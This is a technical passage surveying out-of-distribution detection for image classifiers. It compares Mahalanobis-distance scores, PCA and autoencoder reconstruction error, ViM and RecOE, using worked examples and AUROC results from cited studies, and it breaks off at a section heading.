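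$$p(\phi \mid k) = \frac{h(\phi)\,e^{w_k^\top\phi}}{C_k}$$

lead to a softmax with weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k = \log\pi_k-\log C_k$. Here $C_k$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one, and $h$ can be almost any positive function. For Gaussian classes $h(\phi)=e^{-\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi/2}$, and for Poisson counts $h(n)=1/n!$. Because $h$ cancels from the class probabilities, good classification is no evidence about it. Yet a density score depends heavily on $h$, which largely determines how likely features are far from every class mean.

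This weakens one of Lee and colleagues' experiments supporting the Gaussian assumption. They labelled test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax's accuracy. But choosing among known classes depends only on the ratios between their densities, which do not involve $h$. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) fitted three density models to features from the last block of a CIFAR-10 network: Gaussians with a shared covariance, Gaussians with separate covariances, and a Gaussian mixture for each class. Accuracy on the known classes was between 89.9% and 90.5% for all three, while AUROC against SVHN house numbers ranged from 0.900 to 0.942.

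### Distance and density

The logarithm of the density is usually easier to handle than the density itself. If each class has its own covariance $\Sigma_k$, and $D_k$ uses that covariance, then

$$\log p(\phi \mid k) = -\tfrac12\left(D_k + \log|\Sigma_k| + d\log 2\pi\right)$$

With a shared covariance, the last two terms are the same for every class and every image, so the class with the smallest distance also has the highest density, and both quantities rank images by familiarity in the same order. With separate covariances, $\log|\Sigma_k|$ varies from class to class, so the score has to use the full log-likelihood, as Ahuja and colleagues point out.

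A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Class A has mean 0 and variance 1, class B has mean 11.5 and variance 100, and the input is at 1.5.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the mean | 1.5 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.25 | 1 |
| Log-density | −2.04 | −3.72 |

The input is only one standard deviation from B's mean, so a distance score assigns it to B. A density score assigns it to A instead, because the value is more than five times as likely under A as under B. B spreads its probability over such a wide range that no single value is very likely under it.

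Separate covariances describe the classes more accurately but need far more data to estimate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with 512 features, a covariance matrix estimated from one class has no inverse and the distance is undefined. Pooling the classes provides 50,000 images for a single matrix. Ahuja and colleagues instead kept separate covariances and reduced the features to the directions that carry 99.5% of the variance.

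Taking the smallest distance also ignores every class except the nearest. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) starts from the total density of the features over all classes and rejects an image when that density is too low. For equally common classes with a shared covariance, this replaces the smallest distance with $-\log\sum_k e^{-D_k/2}$. The change is usually minor because the sum can alter the log-density by at most $\log K$, or 2.3 for ten classes, whereas the log-density of known images would vary by about 16 either way with 512 Gaussian features.

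### What the score assumes

The score relies on three assumptions: the features of each known class are roughly Gaussian, all the classes share one covariance, and unknown images have features where the density is low. A developer can check the first two using known images alone. The score can still work when an assumption is violated. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) call the shared covariance implausible and try to explain why the method still works so well.

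The premise about unknown images is harder to guarantee, because training shapes only the features of known images. If an airplane gets almost the same features as a truck, it will be close to the truck mean, and even a perfect Gaussian fit to the trucks would not help detect it.

### Perturbed inputs and several layers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Before scoring an image, they shift every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest class:

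$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x)\big)$$

They then compute the score of $\hat{x}$. They treat known and unknown images the same way, and the refinement helps if it moves known images closer to their class by more than it does unknown ones.

The other refinement uses features from several depths of the network, because the final features may have lost details that reveal an unknown image. At the end of each block of layers, the method averages each feature map over the image to get a vector, fits class means and a shared covariance, and computes a score $S_\ell$. The combined score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell S_\ell(x)$.

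To choose $\varepsilon$ and the weights $\alpha_\ell$ in their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 known images and 1,000 unknown images from the same dataset as the unknown test images. They fitted the weights by logistic regression, so the detector for SVHN was in effect a small classifier trained to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN. A developer who does not know what unknown inputs to expect cannot tune the detector this way. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites two earlier studies in which such tuning biased a detector towards the unknown images it was tuned on.

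Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the tuning can transfer poorly. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, tuning without the unknown dataset used in the test lowered the full method's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.719 on Tiny ImageNet and from 0.979 to 0.688 on LSUN scenes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet fell only from 0.990 to 0.965.

Lee and colleagues anticipated the objection and also tuned with adversarial images in place of unknown ones. These are known images with small pixel changes that increase the classifier's loss. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) considers only results tuned this way, arguing that they are more realistic. But this method requires choosing how strong the pixel changes should be, as *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) finds no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$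 without unknown images and sets it to zero.

### The original results

Lee and colleagues measured how much each refinement contributed on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unknown data. ODIN, which refines the softmax score, was the strongest earlier method.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, final features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
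| with input perturbation | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| with several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| with both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The plain distance beat the softmax but was well behind ODIN. The method beat ODIN only with the refinements, which Lee and colleagues had tuned on SVHN images. ODIN's settings were tuned in the same way. The full method beat both the softmax and ODIN in all 18 combinations of two networks, three known datasets and three unknown datasets for each known one.

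Lee and colleagues also state that the method maintains its performance when tuned without unknown images, but this holds only for some combinations of network and dataset. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC on SVHN fell only from 0.981 to 0.976. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.984 to 0.844, and the FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN did even worse under the same conditions, so the method still ranked above it.

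These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since moved to using only the final features. Only the threshold needs tuning in this version, but its performance varies widely between networks, which Müller and Hein attribute to violations of the Gaussian assumptions.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The plain Mahalanobis distance is weakest on near unknowns. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the distance summing contributions from every direction in feature space. A near unknown may differ from the known classes in only a few directions, and random variation in the others can hide the difference.

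Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated data of 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 within a class. Two known classes have means of −1 and 1 in one feature, and the unknown inputs centre on −3 and 3 in that feature. The other 1,023 features have the same distribution for known and unknown inputs. A typical unknown input is 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the informative feature, which adds 64 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. But known inputs have squared distances of about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45, so an extra 64 is often too small to identify an unknown input. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.83, and Ren and colleagues measured 0.831, even though the informative feature alone separates known from unknown inputs completely.

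Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training images together, ignoring the labels, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The score subtracts the distance to this background model:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_k D_k(x) - D_0(x), \qquad D_0(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_0)$$

Up to a constant and a factor of −2, $D_k - D_0$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. An image counts as familiar if the Gaussian for one class fits its features much better than the Gaussian for all known images. In the simulation, the 1,023 uninformative features contribute almost equally to both distances, so they largely cancel. In the informative feature, the background variance is about 1.06, so an unknown input at 3 contributes 64 − 8.5 = 55.5, while a known input at 1 contributes −0.9, and the AUROC rises to 1.

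The same cancellation limits what the relative score can detect. $\Sigma_0$ equals $\Sigma$ plus a term for the spread of the class means, and the means of $K$ classes spread over at most $K-1$ directions. Everything outside those directions cancels exactly, so with ten classes and 512 features the score uses at most nine directions.

The relative score suits near unknowns better than far ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi had proposed using the background distance $D_0$ alone as a score. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the unknown, its AUROC was 0.939, the same as for the distance to the nearest class. The nine directions of greatest variance were enough to classify the known images, but the other 503 detected SVHN just as well as all 512 did. The relative score would presumably discard much of that evidence. For near unknowns, there is less evidence to discard. Ren and colleagues found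 that $D_0$ had an AUROC of only 0.529 with CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as unknown.

The comparison of scores covers networks trained from scratch and a large vision transformer already trained on other images. The transformer was tested before and after fine-tuning (further training on the known classes). The table gives AUROC.

| Network | Known / unknown | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax |
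|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Transformer, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| Transformer, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.849 | 0.897 | – |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.995 |

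For the networks trained from scratch, the plain distance did worse than the softmax score, and subtracting the background made it slightly better than the softmax score. The gain was largest for the transformer without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the plain distance did better than the version with the background subtracted. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not help distinguish classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to cancel.

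More recent networks fit this pattern. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared the two scores on many large pretrained networks, with ImageNet as the known data. The relative distance was better in most settings, and it helped most for networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

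## What each score measures in the linear case

When the autoencoder is linear and the known data form one Gaussian class, reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance are sums of the same squared coordinates with different weights, even though the first comes from a decoder and the second from a probability model.

Principal component analysis (PCA) supplies these coordinates. It takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training vectors and finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions, the principal components, are the eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_d$ of $\Sigma$, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. An input $x$ has the coordinates $y_i = u_i^\top(x-\mu)$. PCA compresses $x$ by keeping only the first $k$ coordinates, and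 rebuilds it by setting the others to zero:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i u_i$$

PCA is an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, notes that no other linear reconstruction from $k$ numbers has a smaller total squared error on the training data than PCA. A linear autoencoder trained to the minimum of its loss therefore retains the same subspace. Its code may mix the PCA coordinates, for example by storing $y_1+y_2$ and $y_1-y_2$ instead of $y_1$ and $y_2$, but the rebuilt vector and the error stay the same. The result does not require Gaussian data. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves it for any input distribution when the code is a single number.

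### One Gaussian class

In these coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance $D$ and the reconstruction error $E$ are

$$D(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad E(x) = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d} y_i^2$$

The reconstruction error leaves out the $k$ retained coordinates, so it does not depend on an input's position inside the retained subspace. An input in that subspace can be arbitrarily far from every known example and still have zero error. A non-linear autoencoder replaces the subspace with a curved surface, but if it reconstructs points on that surface exactly, their error is also zero wherever they lie on it.

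The scores also weight the discarded coordinates differently. On known inputs, each coordinate contributes 1 to $D$ on average, whereas a discarded coordinate contributes its variance $\lambda_i$ to $E$. The discarded directions with the largest variance therefore dominate $E$, which may fail to detect a departure in a direction where known inputs hardly vary.

Suppose a class has two coordinates with variances 9 and 0.25, and PCA keeps the first. The error is $y_2^2$, and the distance is $y_1^2/9 + y_2^2/0.25$. The square of a standard Gaussian variable is below 3.84 in 95% of cases, so the 95% threshold for the error is 3.84 × 0.25, or about 0.96. The sum of two such squares is below 5.99 in 95% of cases, so the threshold for the distance is 5.99.

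| Input | Error | Threshold 0.96 | Distance | Threshold 5.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | 0 | accept | 16 | reject |
| (0, 1.5) | 2.25 | reject | 9 | reject |
| (0, 1.1) | 1.21 | reject | 4.84 | accept |

Each score rejects an input that the other accepts. The input (12, 0) is four standard deviations from the mean, so the distance score rejects it, but the error score accepts it because it lies entirely within the retained subspace. The input (0, 1.1) is 2.2 standard deviations from the mean in the discarded direction. The error score rejects it because its threshold is 1.96 standard deviations in that direction. The distance score accepts it because its threshold is 2.45 when the other coordinate is zero, which is higher because it allows for ordinary variation in both directions.

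The more coordinates there are, the further a single one can deviate without being flagged. With 512 Gaussian features, if 511 coordinates contribute their average of 1 each to the squared Mahalanobis distance, the remaining one can deviate by about 7.4 standard deviations before the total reaches its 95% threshold. Ren and colleagues' simulation showed the same effect.

### When the Gaussian score contains the error

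Ordinary PCA defines no probabilities. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, derived it from a model that does. The model generates each vector from a short Gaussian code $z$ of $k$ numbers, plus noise of equal variance in every direction:

$$x = \mu + Wz + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The covariance of $x$ is $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$. When the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, as *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) explains, it reproduces the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ exactly and replaces all the others with their average, $\sigma^2$. The Mahalanobis distance under this model is therefore

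$$D_{\text{PPCA}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \frac{E(x)}{\sigma^2}$$

The sum measures how unusual the input's position is within the subspace, and the last term is the rescaled reconstruction error. The lecture notes *DFFS and DIFS* trace this split to Moghaddam and Pentland's 1997 work on object recognition, where the two parts are the distance in feature space and the distance from that space. The loss of a variational autoencoder similarly adds a penalty on unusual codes to the reconstruction error.

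The worked example discards only one direction, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the formula gives the same distances as before. With several discarded directions, the formula is an approximation. If two discarded directions have variances of 0.4 and 0.1, the average is again 0.25, and a deviation of 1 in either direction adds 4 to the distance. The full Mahalanobis distance would add 2.5 for the direction with variance 0.4 and 10 for the other.

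When $\sigma^2$ is very small, reconstruction error alone is nearly enough. The last term in the formula then outweighs the others for any input noticeably outside the subspace, so both scores rank such inputs in almost the same order. They still rank inputs inside the subspace differently.

### Several classes

With several known classes, the Gaussian score is the smallest distance from the input to any class mean. Reconstruction error can be computed using one subspace fitted to all the known data, or using a separate subspace for each class and taking the smallest error. These two methods can lead to opposite decisions for the same input.

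Suppose two classes have means at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and each has a variance of 0.25 horizontally and 1 vertically. Because the means are 20 apart, the combined data vary far more horizontally than vertically, so a single component fitted to both classes is horizontal. A single component fitted to either class alone is vertical.

| Input | Global error | Smallest per-class error | Smallest distance |
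|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| (−10, 5) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 95% threshold | 3.84 | 0.96 | 5.99 |

The Gaussian score rejects both (0, 0) and (−10, 5). The global error accepts (0, 0), which lies midway between the classes and resembles neither. The per-class error rejects (0, 0) but accepts (−10, 5), which is five standard deviations from the nearest mean along that class's main direction.

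Separate subspaces also seem to help on real features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tested PCA reconstruction error on the features of trained classifiers, with and without using the predicted class's subspace. The class-specific version ranked inputs better in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on fine-tuned vision transformers. However, it needs labels and enough images per class to fit each subspace.

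### Which components detect unknown images

Kamoi and Kobayashi used the decomposition to find out which terms of the Mahalanobis distance help detect unknown inputs. They applied PCA to the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, then trained a simple classifier on subsets of the components. The first nine components gave 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. Components 10 to 512 gave only 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

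They then computed the distance from the corresponding terms alone and used it to detect SVHN house numbers. The components that were nearly useless for classification gave an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.939 for the full distance. The first nine components gave 0.881, slightly below the 0.893 of plain Euclidean distance. The two sets of components differ between the tests, because the detection test computed them from features with the nearest class mean subtracted, whereas the classification test left the means in. The background distance, which leaves the means in throughout, showed the same pattern.

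The explanation presumably lies in the training. A classifier has to separate ten classes, which takes at most nine directions, and known images vary little in most of the others. Training doesn't constrain unknown images this way. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the features of unknown images varied more than those of known images, even along components with very little variance. Dividing by that small variance turns a slight deviation into a large distance.

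This undercuts the justification for the Gaussian score, which Lee and colleagues derived from the link between Gaussian classes and the softmax. If the score worked by measuring how well an image fits one known class, the directions that separate the classes should matter most. Kamoi and Kobayashi also reasoned that a score based on different information from the softmax should combine well with a softmax score, and it did. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with Tiny ImageNet as the unknown images, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC had fallen to 0.719 after tuning on different unknown images. ODIN, a softmax-based score, had an AUROC of 0.682, and the combination had 0.864.

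A reconstruction error on the same features would add up terms from only the low-variance directions. So on this network, the Gaussian score behaved much like a reconstruction error with each term divided by the variance in its direction.

This does not hold for every network. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance from only the first or only the last components of several large pretrained networks. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (a larger collection than the usual 1,000 classes) did best mainly with the low-variance components, but some other networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance ones. *ReMaD* (2026) does the opposite of Kamoi and Kobayashi and drops the low-variance directions from the Mahalanobis distance, on the grounds that dividing by a small variance magnifies noise. In *A Systematic Analysis*, projecting features onto their main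 components before computing the distance improved detection in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks.

### Reconstruction error on classifier features

Kamoi and Kobayashi kept the division by variance. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, tested the plain error, which they call the feature reconstruction error. They pass an image through a trained classifier, project its features onto a PCA subspace and measure the length of what the projection leaves out:

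$$\text{FRE}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \hat{\phi}(x) \rVert$$

This is the square root of $E$ computed on features $\phi(x)$, so it ranks images in the same order. The classifier needs no retraining and there is no decoder network.

The comparison covered a ResNet18 classifier for CIFAR-10, a larger Wide ResNet for CIFAR-100, and a small ResNet20 for SVHN. The Gaussian scores were the Mahalanobis distance with shared covariance and the log-likelihood under separate Gaussians fitted inside the retained subspace. The table gives AUROC for the layer nearest the output.

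| Known / unknown | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Likelihood in subspace | Feature reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.743 | 0.736 | 0.811 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.847 | 0.906 | 0.894 | 0.928 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.968 | 0.960 |
| SVHN / LSUN | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.960 |

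The reconstruction error beat the Mahalanobis distance in all six cases, though the difference was negligible on CIFAR-10 against LSUN. It beat the likelihood inside the subspace in only two. Ndiour and colleagues describe the reconstruction error and this likelihood as complementary, because an unknown image can lie far from the subspace and still project onto an ordinary point in it. The two scores correspond to the two parts of the probabilistic PCA distance, and each detected most unknown images on its own.

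The comparison is not entirely even because Ndiour and colleagues chose how much variance to retain using a separate dataset of unknown inputs, Tiny ImageNet. The Mahalanobis baseline has no such setting, although they reported its best result across several ways of averaging the feature maps.

At earlier layers the linear error could fail badly. In the middle layer they tested on the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.485, worse than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.864. They attribute such failures to features that lie on a curved surface, and kernel PCA, a non-linear extension of PCA, raised the AUROC to 0.924. The number of discarded directions may also matter. Retaining 99.5% of the variance takes 29 of 512 directions at the layer nearest the output but 239 of 256 at the middle layer, which leaves only 17 directions in which an error could appear.

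*Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2022) recommends its method partly on the grounds that it needs only a few dot products, whereas Gaussian scores need density estimation in many dimensions. The paper gives no timings. By a rough count, with 512 features and 29 retained directions, projecting and rebuilding take about 30,000 multiplications, while multiplying by a full 512 × 512 matrix takes about 262,000. However, the experiments used one subspace per class, and ten subspaces of that size would need about 300,000 multiplications, more than a single shared covariance matrix needs. All these counts are small compared with the ResNet18 itself, which has 11.2 million parameters and uses nearly all of them at least once per image.

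Numerical stability is perhaps a better argument for reconstruction error. The final features of all the CIFAR-10 training images span only 85 of the 512 dimensions, so even the shared covariance matrix has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance must be modified. The reconstruction error involves no division, so it remains well defined.

### ViM: adding the logits to the residual

A reconstruction error from one global subspace contains no information about individual classes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, add that information from the logits. They call the part of the features outside the global subspace the residual, $r(x)$, and turn its length into an extra logit for an imaginary "unknown" class. The softmax probability of this class is the score. It ranks images in the same order as

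$$\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert - \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The subtracted term is large when the classifier produces a large logit for some known class. The constant $\alpha$ scales the extra logit so that its average over the training images matches the average of the largest real logit, so setting $\alpha$ requires no unknown images.

Wang and colleagues used ImageNet as the known data and four other datasets as the unknown data. The table gives AUROC for BiT, a large convolutional network. The "logits only" row uses only the formula's second term, the energy score.

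| Score | Textures | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits only | 0.811 | 0.636 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Residual only | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.839 | 0.915 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

The residual worked extremely well on textures but poorly on iNaturalist, which consists of photographs of plant and animal species. Its average length was 8.16 on textures and 4.65 on iNaturalist, the smallest of the four averages. Photographs of unfamiliar species apparently produce features close to the subspace of ImageNet features, so detection has to rely on their position within that subspace or on the logits. ViM had the best average on all six networks tested, though it beat the Mahalanobis distance by only 0.002 on two of them.

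### Subspaces trained on example unknowns

All the subspaces so far come from known images alone. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also train on images that belong to none of the known classes, a practice called outlier exposure. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for known features and another for the features of these example unknowns. Training lowers each group's reconstruction error in its own subspace, penalises errors below a set margin in the other group's subspace, and discourages the subspaces from sharing directions. It adjusts the classifier at the same time. With higher values for less familiar inputs, the score is

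$$S(x) = E_{\text{known}}(x) - E_{\text{example}}(x)$$

The results below are for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the known data, averaged over four unknown datasets. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance computed after rescaling every feature vector to length one.

| Method | Example unknowns | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error | no | 0.574 | 84.4% |
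| Mahalanobis | no | 0.585 | 83.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | no | 0.881 | 49.5% |
| RecOE, network frozen | yes | 0.882 | 46.8% |
| RecOE, network retrained | yes | 0.911 | 36.3% |

Not all of RecOE's gain over PCA comes from the learned subspaces. RecOE also rescales the features to length one, and that step alone raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.585 to 0.881. With the network frozen, learning the subspaces from example unknowns gave about the same AUROC as Mahalanobis++, which uses no example unknowns. Most of the remaining gain came from retraining the network, which also raised accuracy on the known classes from 68.7% to 75.7%.

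RecOE's advantage was largest on near unknowns, where its AUROC was 0.885 against 0.815 for Mahalanobis++. On far unknowns, Mahalanobis++ was slightly ahead, with 0.948 against 0.936. The choice of example unknowns also matters. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as example unknowns, RecOE had a better FPR95 than ordinary outlier exposure, which works on the classifier's outputs, but a lower AUROC (0.808 against 0.858).

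### Pixels or features

The algebra holds for any vector $x$, so either score can be computed on pixels or on features. The best-known methods, however, compute reconstruction error on pixels, as C2AE does, and fit Gaussian models to features. Comparing an autoencoder with Lee and colleagues' detector therefore changes both the score and the input. If the Gaussian detector performs better, the reason may be the features, which come from a network trained with labels and sometimes on millions of additional images.

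What any score can detect also depends on whether it is computed on features or pixels. Both scores miss an airplane if they are computed on features and the classifier represents it like a truck. An unusual carpet behind a dog can affect both scores when they are computed on pixels.

Within one network, the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of score. On the CIFAR-10 network that Ndiour and colleagues tested against LSUN, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.951 at the layer nearest the output, 0.725 at the middle layer and 0.988 at the earliest of the three. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also finds that how well this distance separates known from unknown images differs greatly between shallow and deep layers. Adding features from lower layers does not reliably help. Wang and colleagues found that doing so on BiT cut the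 average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.866 to 0.56.

Results also differ widely between networks. Across the six networks in the ViM experiments, the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.850 to 0.960. On each network, it was within 0.031 of the residual's average AUROC.

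## Unknown images that an autoencoder reconstructs well

Reconstruction error separates known from unknown images only if the autoencoder reconstructs the unknown ones worse. A linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs any input in its retained subspace, even one far from all the training data. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes examine whether non-linear autoencoders have the same problem.

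### Low error beyond and between the known data

An autoencoder with ReLU units can perfectly reconstruct an input that is far from every training example. Suppose every known input has two equal coordinates between 1 and 2. The encoder adds the coordinates and applies a ReLU, and the decoder outputs half the code for each coordinate. The input (2, 2) has the code 4, and the decoder returns (2, 2). The input (1000, 1000) has the code 2000, and the decoder returns (1000, 1000).

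Larger networks can reconstruct inputs well far from the data in some directions. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, a ray leading away from the data eventually enters a region where no further ReLU switches on or off. There the autoencoder computes $\hat{x} = \Gamma x + B$ with a fixed matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $B$. Moving the input a distance $s$ in the direction $u$ moves the reconstruction by $s\,\Gamma u$. If $\Gamma u = u$, the input and reconstruction move together and the error doesn't grow. If $\Gamma u = 1.01u$, they separate by only 0.01 per unit of distance, so the error can stay low for a long way. In most other directions, the error grows quickly.

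Bouman and Heskes then trained autoencoders with a one-dimensional code on artificial two-dimensional data and mapped the reconstruction error across the plane. With 100 points from a single Gaussian, a ReLU network reconstructed points in a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the data occupied. With points scattered around a parabola, the low-error region continued in a straight line past the end of the data. The same happened with a much larger network.

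A different failure occurred when the data formed two separate clusters: the error was also low in the gap between them. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive or negative inputs, largely prevented low error beyond the data but not between the clusters. In a band across the gap, the error was lower than for many, but not all, training points. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train, so most image autoencoders use ReLUs and apply a sigmoid only at the output.

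### Decoded images that are not digits

For their image experiments, Bouman and Heskes trained autoencoders on a few of the MNIST digits. Each code had only two numbers, so they could search the codes on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed the image through the autoencoder, and recorded the reconstruction error.

An autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 had a low-error area outside the codes of the training images. An image decoded from this area shared some features with the three digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47. In a second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, an image that mixed the two digits had an error of 0.022, against a training minimum of 1.61. Any error threshold that accepts at least one training image also accepts the unknown image from the same network. Another low-error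 area in the second network was harmless because it contained slanted 1s.

Comparing these images' errors with the training minimum exaggerates the failure, because the images came from the decoder. A code of two numbers cannot hold the details of real handwriting, so every real digit has some error, whereas a decoded image contains only what the decoder can draw. Coming from the decoder does not fully explain the low errors, though, because the error fell below 0.1 only in particular areas of the grid. The experiment does not show whether a camera or scanner would ever produce such an image. The encoder also maps many images to the same code, so a real image with one of these codes could still have a large error.

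Bouman and Heskes report that the effect also depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and that low-error regions sometimes vanished after one pass over the data and reappeared after the next. They argue that this variability is itself a problem, because a user who has only known images cannot judge whether a particular network will fail on future ones. This seems right, but it shows only that failures are possible and hard to rule out, not that they are common. They recommend searching for low-error images before relying on a network, using gradient descent when the code has too many dimensions to search on a grid, though such a search cannot prove that no failures exist.

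### Real unknown images

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the remaining one as unknown, repeating this for each digit. Reconstruction error detected the unknown digit with an average AUROC of 0.677, ranging from 0.131 for the digit 1 to 0.902 for the digit 8. An AUROC of 0.131 means that a random 1, though absent from training, had a smaller error than a random known digit about 87% of the time.

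The failures were even worse on photographs. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary autoencoder and of a normalised one, whose training penalises low reconstruction error on inputs unlike the known images.

| Unknown images | CIFAR-10 known: ordinary | CIFAR-10 known: normalised | ImageNet known: ordinary | ImageNet known: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.006 | 0.963 | 0.005 | 0.966 |
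| SVHN house numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 | 0.102 | 0.985 |
| CelebA faces | 0.655 | 0.887 | 0.325 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.650 | 0.819 | 0.915 | 0.994 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ordinary autoencoder nearly always had a smaller error on plain grey images than on photographs like those it was trained on. Reversing the score would catch the grey images and most house numbers but accept all the noise.

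The severity of the failure depends on the network and its training. Yong and Brintrup's autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.686 with CIFAR photographs as known and SVHN as unknown, while Yoon and colleagues measured 0.175 on the same pairing. The gap is hard to explain without knowing which differences between the experiments mattered, but neither AUROC is high enough for a good detector.

### Copying, shared features and weak activations

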